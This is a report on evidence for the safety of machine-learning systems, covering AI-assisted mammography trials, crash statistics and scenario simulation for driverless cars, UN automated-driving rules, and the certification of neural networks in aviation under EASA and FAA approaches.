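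The evidence is stronger that the AI method found more cancers at the screening itself, detecting 80.5% of them compared with 73.8% under standard reading. It was equally good at clearing healthy women. In earlier results from the trial, summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, the AI method reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. For a health service short of radiologists, a method that is probably no worse and takes much less work is a good trade-off.

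The trial covered one country and one round of screening. AJMC (2026) notes that less experienced radiologists might get different results and that the researchers did not record race or ethnicity. A hospital with a very different mix of patients would therefore need to check the model locally. The trial also tested a model working with radiologists, so it provides little evidence about letting software clear scans alone.

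MASAI worked because missed cancers were common enough to count. Two years of follow-up produced nearly a hundred failures in each group of about 53,000 women. An aircraft system that failed once in a billion hours would need 93 billion hours to produce as many failures as the standard group had. The fleet of a thousand airliners would take about 31,000 years to fly that long. The Swedish trial was also safe to run because at least one radiologist still read every scan, while passengers on an aircraft with faulty flight controls may have no such protection.

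People on both sides of the argument about driverless cars compare them with medical trials. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who argues that doctors stop a trial early when a treatment is working overwhelmingly well, and that cities should adopt driverless cars for the same reason. He also quotes an author who says that regulators would have halted a drug trial after so many deaths. That argument is weak, because people die in many drug trials, and deaths count against a drug only if more people die with it than without it. The neurosurgeon's argument is better, but it assumes a fair comparison group. Nobody randomly assigns journeys to robotaxis and human drivers, so researchers have to adjust for differences in roads, weather and times of day.

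### Can injuries and near misses stand in for deaths?

Researchers who can't wait for enough deaths can count injuries, which are more common. In RAND's figures, American drivers had about 70 reported injuries for every death. In Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, Shladover puts fatal crashes at one per 3.6 million hours of driving and injury crashes at one per 61,000, a ratio of about 59. A fleet can therefore accumulate a useful injury record in a few million miles.

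Injury records can be used to predict deaths only if driverless cars have the same mix of mild and severe crashes as human drivers, and they probably don't. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites earlier work in which Waymo's largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, and the mix changes when one type of crash falls more than the rest.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that of 77 injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, low-speed crashes cause 70 of the injuries but only 0.35 of the deaths. A fleet that prevents 90% of low-speed crashes and no others would have 82% fewer injuries but only 29% fewer deaths. Deaths might instead fall by more than injuries. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes, and a robotaxi has no driver who could be drunk. Comparisons are also difficult because people may leave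 about a quarter of injuries and 60% of crashes unreported, while a driverless fleet may report nearly all of its own.

Insurers cannot wait for deaths either, but they can use claims for injuries and damaged property. They also face the problem of new cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) is about how to price cover for a fleet entering conditions that differ from those in its record.

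Near misses are more common still. They are often measured by time to collision, the number of seconds before two road users would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review of this work, explains that a count of near misses alone doesn't show how likely a crash is. Researchers estimate that likelihood with extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, by fitting a curve to the closest encounters and extending it to zero seconds, where a collision happens. Some recent studies have done this with sensor data from self-driving cars in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

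The result depends on the shape of the curve where there are few data. Suppose cars come within two seconds of a collision 1,000 times in a million miles, and within one second 100 times. If the last second brings another tenfold drop, there will be ten collisions. If drivers brake so hard at the end that the drop is a hundredfold, there will be one. Butler and Finelli similarly warned that, for software, a model that works at moderate failure rates may be wrong at very low ones.

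A car's crashes may also have different causes from its near misses. A car that brakes slightly late will have many close encounters before it hits anybody, but one that cannot recognise a person in an unusual costume may have almost none, because such people are rare and the car drives normally until it meets one. Counting near misses should therefore be better for revealing common weaknesses than for ruling out rare ones. No published study seems to have measured how well near misses predict deaths in driverless cars, and this would be difficult with so few deaths.

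Disengagements, when a human test driver takes over from the software, have a similar weakness. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning a test programme but not for deciding whether a car is safe. The overall trend can improve even when a new version is worse than the last, and a driver who takes over early may prevent many harmless manoeuvres along with a few dangerous ones.

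Shladover wants regulators to make developers report every crash, near miss and human takeover. Independent researchers could then at least check whether the fleets with the most near misses go on to have the most injuries.

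## Can chosen scenarios and simulation replace experience?

Most of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be uneventful. Engineers could drive far less if they picked out the difficult moments, staged each on a track or in a computer simulation, and worked out a crash rate from the results. This is called scenario-based testing, and the global regulation on driverless cars that UN members agreed in June 2026 depends heavily on it.

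### How to test a cut-in

A common difficult moment is the cut-in, when a car from the next lane moves into the gap ahead. To build test cases, engineers list the quantities that vary between cut-ins, such as the speeds of both cars, the gap between them, and how fast the other car moves sideways. They give each quantity a range, ideally with a record of how often each value occurs in real traffic. They then choose one value for each quantity to get a case they can run. For example, a car doing 15 miles per hour might cross the lane line 15 metres ahead of a test car doing 37.

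The run also needs a pass mark, and it can't be "never crash", because somebody can always swerve in a metre ahead. UN Regulation 157, an earlier set of rules for cars that keep their own lane on motorways, sets a limit based on time to collision. If the test car has had time to see the other one moving sideways, it must avoid a crash whenever the time to collision at the lane line is more than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

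where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first part is v/2a, the smallest time to collision at which braking at 6 metres per second squared can still prevent a crash, and the rest allows for a short delay. Here the difference is about 10 metres per second, so the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. The test car must cope with a gap of 15 metres, but the rule would excuse a crash at 10.

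A list of passes and failures doesn't show how often a car would crash, because the hardest cases are also the rarest. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) estimates a car's risk by multiplying how often each scenario occurs by the chance of a crash in it and the harm a crash would do, then adding the results for all scenarios. The table applies this method to cut-ins, using invented figures and leaving out the harm.

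| Gap at the lane line | Cut-ins per million miles | Chance of a crash in simulation | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30 metres | 50,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.00005 |
| 10 to 30 metres | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| Under 10 metres | 5 | 1 in 50 | 0.1 |

The total is 0.11 crashes per million miles, or about one every nine million miles. Nearly all of it comes from the tightest cut-ins, which are assumed to happen five times per million miles. If they happen 15 times instead, the crash rate almost triples.

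So someone still has to count rare events on real roads, and it takes 20 million miles of traffic to see a hundred of these. Using ordinary traffic makes this easier, since a drone above a motorway can record thousands of cars in a day. But people may drive differently around a robotaxi than around each other. For example, they probably cut in more often in front of a cautious car that leaves a long gap ahead of it.

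Much of this method was developed in PEGASUS, a German project that ran from January 2016 to June 2019, according to *PEGASUS*, a project page from DLR, the country's aerospace research centre. BASt, the federal road research institute, puts the project's budget at 34.5 million euros, nearly half of it public money. Carmakers and researchers wanted a test that everyone would accept. Slides from PEGASUS (2019) describe their example, a "highway chauffeur" that follows traffic and changes lanes at up to 130 kilometres per hour. The method has five main steps and ends in a written safety argument, according to *Vorgehensweisen zum systematischen Testen auf Basis der PEGASUS Methode* by Göhner, Löcklin and Weyrich.

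PEGASUS researchers kept their catalogue of basic scenarios short by sorting them by where another vehicle starts and which part of the test car it could hit. This works on a motorway, which has no junctions, cyclists or pedestrians. ISO 34502, the international standard that followed in 2022, also deals mainly with motorways. Engineers who follow it look for hazards in what the car perceives, how other traffic behaves, and how well the car can control its own motion, for instance on ice. City streets, where most robotaxis work, need a much longer catalogue.

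### Making rare crashes common

Suppose that one cut-in in a million is of a dangerous kind, and the car crashes in a tenth of those. The chance p of a crash in any one cut-in is then one in ten million. An engineer who simulates n ordinary cut-ins will see about np crashes, give or take √(np), so the relative error is about 1/√(np). Getting it down to 10% takes a hundred crashes, and therefore

n ≈ 100/p = 1 billion runs.

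Importance sampling gets the same precision from far fewer runs. The engineer makes half of the simulated cut-ins dangerous, which is 500,000 times their natural share, and corrects for this by counting each crash in them as only 1/500,000 of a crash. About 5% of the runs now end in a crash, and

5% ÷ 500,000 = 1 in 10 million,

which is the right answer. About 1,900 runs are enough for a 10% error.

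The correction is exact on average, but it can mislead an engineer who is wrong about which cut-ins are dangerous. Suppose the car also crashes once in every million ordinary cut-ins, perhaps because it sometimes fails to see a white lorry against a bright sky. The true crash rate is then eleven times the original figure. Only 950 of the 1,900 runs are ordinary cut-ins, so there is about a 99.9% chance that none of them ends in such a crash. In that case the engineer will still report the original figure, with the same 10% margin of error.

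Danger often comes from a sequence of moves by several vehicles, and such sequences are hard to choose by hand. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to choose them. The network controlled the vehicles around the test car. These mostly drove as human drivers do in recordings, but at critical moments one would make a hostile move. The method then corrected for how unlikely a human driver was to make that move.

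Reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and reward, usually struggles with this task because of the curse of rarity. Feng and colleagues removed the harmless moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They then drove a real car among simulated vehicles on a highway track and an urban track. Their method estimated the crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulated driving.

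This produced an answer much faster, but the answer was no closer to reality than the one ordinary simulation would eventually have given, because the crash rate still depended on how realistically the simulated drivers behaved. The simulated vehicles also reached the car's software as data, so the test did not show whether the car's cameras could recognise real ones.

Later work addresses some of the method's limits. Engineers usually choose the hostile moves by testing them on a stand-in model of the car, but moves that trouble the stand-in may not trouble the real car. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) therefore combines several stand-ins and adjusts the mixture as results come in. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) proposes that outside assessors use a fixed set of scenarios,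 like a driving test, followed by statistically weighted traffic. A companion paper applied this assessment to Autoware, a free driving program, which passed 6 of the 14 scenarios and crashed about once every 330 miles, more than a thousand times the human rate. This shows that the assessment can identify a bad driver, which is much easier than certifying an excellent one.

### What is missing from the list?

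Rare-event methods can only sample situations that the simulator can produce. Engineers therefore try to measure coverage, which *SCOUT* (2025) defines as how far a data set includes all the conditions, behaviours and hazards in the operational design domain. Including them all is difficult because the number of possible scenarios is, according to Op den Camp and de Gelder, "virtually infinite".

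The simplest way to measure coverage is to divide each quantity into steps and count how many combinations the engineers have run. A cut-in with five quantities and 20 steps for each has 3.2 million combinations, which is manageable. Adding five more quantities, for things like rain, low sun and a bend in the road, raises the total to about 10 trillion, which would take 10,000 computers 32 years at one second per run. Engineers can instead test every pair of values together at least once, but then they may miss a fault that occurs only when rain, low sun and a bend are all present.

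A perfect coverage score can mean little, because it shows only that the recordings include every category the researchers defined. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) tested several measures on more than 200,000 scenarios from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and found that 100% coverage was possible under certain conditions. But highD contains only about 28,000 miles of driving, and American roads have about one death per 91 million miles. The paper leaves it to future research to determine whether more categories are needed.

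*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) explains why that question is hard. Experts choose the labels for sorting scenarios, and a measure based on those labels cannot detect a kind of scenario that has no label. The paper also describes a statistical approach that treats scenarios as random draws from an urn. If a category makes up a share q of all scenarios, a data set of 3/q scenarios has a 95% chance of including it, by the same arithmetic as the 3/N rule. A 95% chance of including all of a hundred such categories requires about 7.6/q scenarios, or 7.6 million if each category makes up one in a million scenarios.

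However, someone has to choose q, and the calculation ignores categories rarer than q. With a long tail, those categories may together cause most of the remaining crashes. The Good-Turing estimate does not need q, but it depends just as much on what engineers count as a separate category.

Pooling data makes the list of scenarios longer. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe European projects that let engineers search many organisations' scenario databases as if they were one. AI can also suggest scenarios that experts overlooked, which is the aim of *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026). Both should help, but neither shows when the list is complete. Familiar categories can also have gaps. Roadworks are an obvious thing to test, but Waymo's cars drove into a closed construction zone in November.

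### Does the simulator match the road?

The only direct way to find out whether a simulated crash would happen in reality is to stage it. *Exiting the Simulation* (2022) recommends two easier checks. Engineers can compare how well the car's vision works on computer-generated scenes and on real ones, and they can test whether steering and braking have the same effect in the simulator as on the road.

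*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont et al., 2020) compared simulation directly with track tests. It simulated a pedestrian crossing in front of a car, then repeated some of the cases with a real car and a dummy on a Californian test track. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. These percentages are rough because there were few track runs. The simulator was clearly useful for deciding where to look for failures, but about one in 15 of the cases that were safe in simulation were unsafe on the track, which is far too many to show that failures are as rare as one in a million.

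Small model cars make crash tests cheaper, so researchers can run more of them. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared one such car with its digital twin, a simulated copy, and identified the kinds of test whose results carried over well enough to skip the physical version. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) used a small vehicle with a real camera and lidar to compare four set-ups, from pure software to fully physical driving, and found that some failures in one set-up did not occur in another. These experiments help explain why simulators go wrong, but an indoor model car can't show how large the error is on a wet motorway at night. One experiment covered in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) found that the gap between simulation and reality was wider in darkness and rain than in daylight. This matters because most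 pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

Running a simulator more times can't correct for what it leaves out. Suppose a simulator estimates that one in 10 million cut-ins causes a crash, but it omits a sensor fault that causes a crash in one in 10,000. The true crash rate is then about a thousand times the estimate, and another billion runs would reduce the estimate's random error without accounting for the missing fault.

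Newer simulators may narrow the gap. Engineers used to build virtual streets largely by hand, and the results looked like a video game. Some simulators now use a learned world model, a neural network trained on recordings to predict what the car's sensors will pick up next, given what the car does. In 2025 the British developer Wayve introduced GAIA-2, which generates video from several cameras at once. In February 2026 Waymo announced a world model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Waymo's model produces lidar readings as well as images, and engineers can describe the conditions they want in words, such as snow in a city that never gets any.

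These simulators improve vision testing because the car's network receives images much more like those from its own cameras. It is less clear whether they simulate dangerous behaviour accurately. Recordings of ordinary driving contain very few crashes, so a world model has to extrapolate in the situations that matter most. If developers train the simulator and the driving network on the same recordings, both may make the same mistakes. A world model can generate a thousand near misses on request, but developers still need data from real traffic to weight those scenarios by how often they happen.

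A good test would be to predict a fleet's crash rate in a new city from simulation alone, publish the prediction, and compare it with the actual rate a year later. Companies that open in several cities a year are well placed to do this.

### What the UN rules require

The UN's method for assessing driverless cars combines simulation with track tests, tests on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer's procedures, and monitoring once the cars are in service. Track and road tests can expose errors in the simulator. Monitoring can reveal scenarios that nobody had listed, but only after the public has been exposed to them.

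The EU and countries including the United States, China, Japan and the United Kingdom voted on 24 June 2026 to adopt a global technical regulation that takes this approach, according to session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, write a safety case and report on performance after launch. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that simulators must meet "strict credibility criteria" and that the car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

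The rules contain few fixed tests. In March, Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A month earlier, Consumer Reports (2026), the American product-testing organisation, had objected to the draft, arguing that comparing the car with a hypothetical careful driver is not enough without objective criteria for measuring the result.

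That objection is fair, but with a fixed list of tests, carmakers also tend to design cars for the specific tests, as they did with automatic braking. The regulator could counter this by choosing some cases itself. The regulation for countries that approve cars before sale provides for such confirmatory tests, and a European Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would let assessors choose cases inside, at the edge of or outside the car's operational design domain. China plans to add standardised scenarios in its national rules, according to 王's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026). Combining a published core of tests with some unannounced ones would probably work better than using either alone.

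The UN texts do not themselves bind manufacturers yet. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries are expected to start adopting the global regulation into national law but can decline. UN Regulation 185, the parallel text for countries that approve cars before sale, is still open to objections. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that they had six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

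Officials are also still working out how to apply the rules. They may adopt a guidance document in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Papers from an October meeting, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), list the credibility of tests among the matters needing further work. Japan also raised the concern that when a single network handles the whole driving task, engineers may be unable to reproduce a failure or trace its cause. If such a car fails a cut-in test and passes after retraining, the assessor will struggle to tell whether the manufacturer has fixed the underlying weakness or only that case.

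## Why do established safety standards not fit machine learning?

The standard for aircraft software, known as DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe, rests on three assumptions that do not hold for neural networks: that people can write down what the software must do, follow each requirement into the code, and measure how much of the code they have tested. When a programmer repairs hand-written software, an assessor can make the checks the standard relies on, such as reading the changed lines, seeing which requirement they serve and rerunning the tests that exercise them.

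### Requirements, tracing and coverage

Suppose an aircraft must sound a warning if it descends below 500 feet with its wheels still up. The requirement fits in one sentence, and a programmer turns it into a few lines of code. A reviewer then checks that every requirement has code, since otherwise a feature is missing, and that all the code traces back to a requirement, since otherwise it may do something nobody asked for.

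Testers then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. If they ran every test at 2,000 feet, they would see that the line that sounds the warning never ran. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition, here the height and the wheels, can change the outcome by itself.

Now suppose the software is a network that finds the runway in a camera image. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain how this affects each check. Nobody can write down how a runway looks in every light, so the training images define the intended behaviour. Tracing stops at the weights, the numbers set during training, because nobody can tell which requirement a particular weight serves. Coverage no longer shows how thorough the testing was, because every input exercises all the neurons to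 some degree and a single test can score 100%.

One test is enough for full code coverage because the code that runs a network is short. Most of it is a loop that multiplies, adds and, in a common design, replaces negative results with zero. Everything the network has learned about runways is in the weights, which are data. A single photograph of a car park will run every line of the loop and almost certainly take both branches of its only decision, so testers can reach full coverage without testing the network on an image of a runway.

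They could use a stricter measure and record which neurons output zero and which do not. But even a tiny network with 100 such neurons has up to

2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰

patterns, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Many of those patterns can never occur. Still, testers have no accepted measure between these extremes that tells them when they have done enough.

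### Advice against AI in factories and railways

IEC 61508 is the most influential standard for electronic safety equipment outside aviation. It assigns each safety function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, according to how much the function must reduce a risk. A function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, must fail in fewer than one in 10 demands at level 1, one in 100 at level 2, and one in 10,000 at level 4.

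The standard's tables of software techniques mark AI as "not recommended" from level 2 upwards, according to Sovrano and Masetti (2022) in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*.

One failure in 100 demands is a modest target. By the rule of three, 300 realistic demands without a failure would support it, and a good model could pass such a test. But an assessor following IEC 61508 wants to know both how often the equipment works and why. The standard's objection to AI is that it may make it harder to show that software is correct against its specification, free of design faults, simple enough to understand, predictable and testable.

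Sovrano and Masetti think "not recommended" amounts in practice to a ban for much critical infrastructure. Standards for trains, machinery and the process industry, which includes chemical plants, take the same position. Sovrano and Masetti say this rules out, for example, a model that decides when to switch on the heaters that keep railway points free of ice, a use they place at level 3. They expected the EU's AI Act to open such industries to AI by the end of 2024, but the Act's duties for critical infrastructure now start in December 2027.

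The main standard for electronic faults in cars, ISO 26262, is an exception because it doesn't mention AI and so doesn't advise against it. Carmakers could put neural networks into emergency braking without violating the standard, but it gave them no guidance on how to do so safely.

### Aviation's unfinished standard

In June 2019, two bodies that set aviation standards, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, formed a joint group of manufacturers, regulators and researchers to write new standards for software built with machine learning.

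The group was slow from the start. Its first task, a report on how existing standards conflicted with machine learning, was meant to take six months, according to the group's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*. The report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), came out in April 2021, after almost two years. It concluded that the existing methods were not enough on their own.

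The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In mid-2025 EUROCAE was aiming to publish it by the end of that year. The group's slides for an FAA meeting in August 2025, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the third quarter of 2026, and the target is now 31 December 2026. In early December EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, and the group's next meeting was due on the 7th.

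Much of the delay came from the number of comments reviewers submitted. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. A public consultation that summer brought what EUROCAE calls "extensive comments from across the industry". Reviewers of technical standards also submit corrections to wording, so the number of comments doesn't measure how deep the disagreement was. EUROCAE says the group has since reached strong agreement on the technical content, which is plausible, but the document has not yet been published.

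The first issue will cover only supervised learning that is finished before the system enters service, so the network may not keep learning in flight. The group has left security and human factors to separate reports. It plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue, and a preliminary report on it is due in June 2027.

The draft's most important limit is that it goes no higher than design assurance level C. These levels are aviation's grades for how rigorously engineers must develop an item, and they run from A, for items whose failure would be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety. The table shows the levels beside the failure rates that the FAA accepts for each class of failure, along with the results of applying the rule of three to the imaginary fleet of a thousand airliners that together fly three million hours a year.

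| Level | Effect of a failure | Failure-free hours needed to support the accepted rate | Time for the fleet to fly them | In the first issue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 3 billion | 1,000 years | No |
| B | Hazardous | 30 million | 10 years | No |
| C | Major | 300,000 | 5 weeks | Yes |
| D | Minor | 3,000 | 9 hours | Yes |

The limit therefore falls close to the point where direct testing stops being practical. The group does not give this as its reason, and aviation's software levels require careful development but not a measured failure rate. In its slides, the group says the limit guards against the uncertainties of a new technology, and Bezzecchi and colleagues say the members could not agree on any guidance for levels A or B. But a method that nobody can yet trust by itself is much safer to use where testing can catch its mistakes.

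Levels A and B include the functions an airliner depends on to survive, such as its flight controls. Researchers have trained neural networks for critical tasks like avoiding mid-air collisions, but the new standard will not help anyone certify a network at level A or B. In many light aeroplanes, however, EUROCAE notes that level C may be enough even for software whose failure would be catastrophic. The standard's first issue could therefore, in principle, cover a network whose failure would crash a small private aeroplane.

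### Learning assurance and the W

The central idea of the draft is learning assurance. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, developed an early version in a joint study with the Swiss start-up Daedalean, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. Conventional development assurance is a set of planned steps to give confidence that engineers have found and corrected mistakes in requirements, design and code. Learning assurance does the same for mistakes in data and training. Under EASA's definition, the finished model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise well enough to new inputs, and be robust, meaning that small changes to an input should not greatly change the output.

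Where conventional engineers draw their process as a V, the group draws a W, with one V for the learning and a second for putting the result into an aircraft. For the runway finder, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Engineers decide what the runway finder must do, for example locate the runway to within a stated error in daylight, and how often it may be wrong.
2. They write requirements for the data, such as which airports, seasons and approach angles the images must include and how accurate the labels must be. They check the images against these requirements and set some aside for testing.
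3. They train the network and record the data, settings and tools behind each version.
4. They test the trained network on the images they set aside, which completes the first V.
5. They turn the network into a program for the aircraft's computer and develop that program under the existing software and hardware standards.
6. They check that the installed network behaves like the trained one, then test it as part of the whole system. This completes the second V.

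The check in step 6 is needed because an aircraft's computer is much less powerful than the machines used for training, so engineers may have to round the weights to make the network fit. Suppose the network reports a runway whenever its score is above 0.5. Rounding could lower a score of 0.502 to 0.498, and the runway would disappear from the display even though nobody had made an ordinary programming error.

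The group treats the model and the software that prepares its data as one unit, a "machine learning constituent". The standards above and below it stay almost unchanged. System engineers still work out how bad a failure would be, and programmers still follow DO-178C for the code. This is a sensible way to limit the disruption, because adding a camera system trained on photographs doesn't reopen the rules for unrelated parts such as the landing gear.

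Learning assurance only partly makes up for the checks that no longer work. The data requirements replace some of the missing specification. The records let an investigator trace a network back to the images that produced it, though they don't explain why it got a particular image wrong. Engineers also measure how well their data cover the intended conditions, since code coverage is now useless, but as with a catalogue of driving scenarios, they can only count the kinds of condition they thought of.

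EASA also wants "quantifiable generalization bounds", meaning numerical limits on how much worse the network could do on new inputs than on its test images. It has managed an EU-funded research project on how to calculate them. EASA asks for explanations that let engineers investigate a wrong answer and give pilots enough information to judge whether to follow the system's advice. It accepts that a complete explanation of a network may not be possible, and in that case expects extra safety measures.

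The European pilots' association ECA takes a stricter position. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track how they make decisions. Read literally, that would rule out most neural networks. Pilots have good reason for concern, since they must decide within seconds whether to trust a system's advice. However, an explanation can be convincing and wrong, so an accurate record of how often the system errs in conditions like the present ones may help a pilot more.

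### Rules first or applications first

EASA and the FAA have taken opposite approaches to the problem. EASA planned to write general guidance first and approve products afterwards. It published a plan in 2020 and its first detailed guidance, which it calls a concept paper, in 2021. It classifies AI by how it relates to its users. Level 1 AI assists them, Level 2 works together with them, and Level 3 is advanced automation, in which the user may be elsewhere or absent.

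Companies did not have to wait for the final rules. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (April 2022) is a special condition, a legal tool for designs that existing rules don't cover. It requires an applicant to show that its system meets each relevant objective in the concept paper. For now, EASA accepts only networks that finish learning before they enter service, and it accepts none at design assurance level A or B.

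The permanent rules are taking longer. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025. It sets general standards for Levels 1 and 2, and *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular parts of aviation. Public comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. The first proposal also refers to ED-324, a standard that is still a draft.

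A third version of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to harder cases, namely reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems.

It is doubtful whether EASA has approved even a Level 1 system. Guillaume Soudain, who manages its AI programme, said in October 2024 that the framework made a first certification possible in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several manufacturers had applied and that the first approvals were due by the end of that year. Almost a year after the end of 2025, there seems to be no public report of an approval.

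An approval could have happened without publicity, but EASA had a good opportunity to mention one at its September conference in Cologne. The conference included an "AI Olympics", in which ten finalists chosen from 50 entries competed for medals. Ryan describes one finalist, an assistant that helps pilots organise information and compare options in a difficult situation, but mentions no approved product.

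### The cruise-altitude adviser

The FAA started later, in about 2022, and asked companies to bring it real projects. It works out with each applicant how a new design can satisfy the existing rules, and records the agreement in an issue paper. General standards can then follow from this experience. The FAA's roadmap, published in 2024, recommends starting with functions that can do little harm and with models that don't change once in service.

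The best-known project is a cruise-altitude adviser from Collins Aerospace, an American maker of aircraft electronics. It suggests a fuel-efficient altitude to the pilots. The best altitude changes during a flight as the aircraft gets lighter and the wind varies. A conventional algorithm can do this, but it needs a lot of computation, so Collins used a small neural network instead.

Collins deliberately chose a function at level D. The adviser controls nothing, and a pilot who gets a bad suggestion can ignore it. That let the company and the FAA concentrate on what evidence to require without putting passengers at much risk. Collins submitted three kinds of evidence:

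- a description of the network and the conditions in which it was meant to work
- an account of the training data, how Collins had collected and selected them, and how it had trained the network
- test results showing that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The FAA agreed, in an issue paper it approved, that this kind of evidence could show compliance. It did not relax the requirements because the network was only one part of a larger program.

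Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that companies can certify machine learning under existing processes if they supply good enough data. The case supports a more modest conclusion, since they describe an agreement about the method and don't say that an airline is using the adviser. Cofer, one of the three, also works for Collins.

The adviser is also an unusually easy case, even for a level D function. It replaces an existing algorithm, so engineers can calculate the right answer for any input and compare it with the network's. It probably also has few inputs. If there were five, each divided into 100 steps, there would be

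100⁵ = 10 billion

combinations, and a computer checking a million a second would finish in under three hours. The runway finder has neither advantage. Its input is an image with perhaps a million pixels, and no older program can supply the right answer. The FAA's approach has produced an agreed example sooner than Europe's, but it doesn't show how to certify a network that interprets images.

The two regulators also disagree about what a standard should examine. The FAA is concerned that ED-324 focuses on how engineers develop a network and too little on the finished product. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for the installed model and show that the model meets them. These requirements would cover the model's accuracy, its expected error on new data, and the confidence in that estimate. They would also cover its behaviour inside and outside its intended conditions, its sensitivity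 to small input changes, and whether the data include all valid inputs.

The FAA has a point, although DO-178C also regulates the development process more than the result. Engineers trust that process partly because aircraft have flown for decades with software developed under it. Learned software has no such record in aviation. With no previous systems, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the first one only an even chance of success. Until such a record exists, it makes sense to give more weight to evidence about the finished network.

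EASA is less worried about that. It wants the standard published in time to support its own rules, and wants one document for both aircraft and air traffic control. If the two authorities end up with different requirements, manufacturers may have to certify the same product twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this could make some safety improvements too expensive to build. All three work for companies that would pay those costs, but certifying twice is still wasteful if the two sets of evidence are nearly the same.

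### Is machine learning really the cause?

Koopman attributes the poor fit to the learned software. In a talk at a US government workshop in March 2024, he said that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee", meaning the V-model. He argues that careful engineering gives an assessor good reason to believe a system is safe before anyone tests it, and the tests then confirm or refute that belief. If nobody can check a network's requirements or read its design, the assessor starts with much less confidence and needs far more evidence from testing. In the calculations by Zhao and colleagues, an assessor who started with 50% confidence in a car instead of 90% needed about four times as many miles without a death.

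Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, reply that machine learning is only part of the problem. The group includes academics from Braunschweig and engineers from Mercedes-Benz and other companies. They attribute much of the difficulty to the open context, an environment, such as a public road, where nobody can list every possible situation in advance. This difficulty would affect a driverless car even if people had written every line of its software.

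They give the example of a car passing a row of parked vehicles while a pedestrian, hidden from its sensors, is about to step out between two of them. If the engineers never specified that people might be hidden there, the car may be going too fast to stop. The fault would be the same whether a programmer wrote the code from that specification or a network learned from data without such scenes. In both cases, the engineers must first add hidden areas to the specification. The work becomes specific to machine learning only after that, for example when someone has to label the hidden areas in the training images.

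Nolte and colleagues accept that networks bring problems of their own: engineers cannot read a network's reasoning, a slight change in its input can greatly change its output, and it needs arguments about data that hand-written software does not. Koopman also knows about the open context, since his argument about the heavy tail concerns surprises on the road. They disagree mostly about whether the networks or the open context is the more basic problem.

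The cruise-altitude adviser is good evidence for Koopman. Its context is about as closed as a context can be, and engineers can calculate the right answers. Collins and the FAA still needed a special agreement, because tracing and code coverage don't work even on a simple network. If the open context were the whole problem, the normal process should have been enough.

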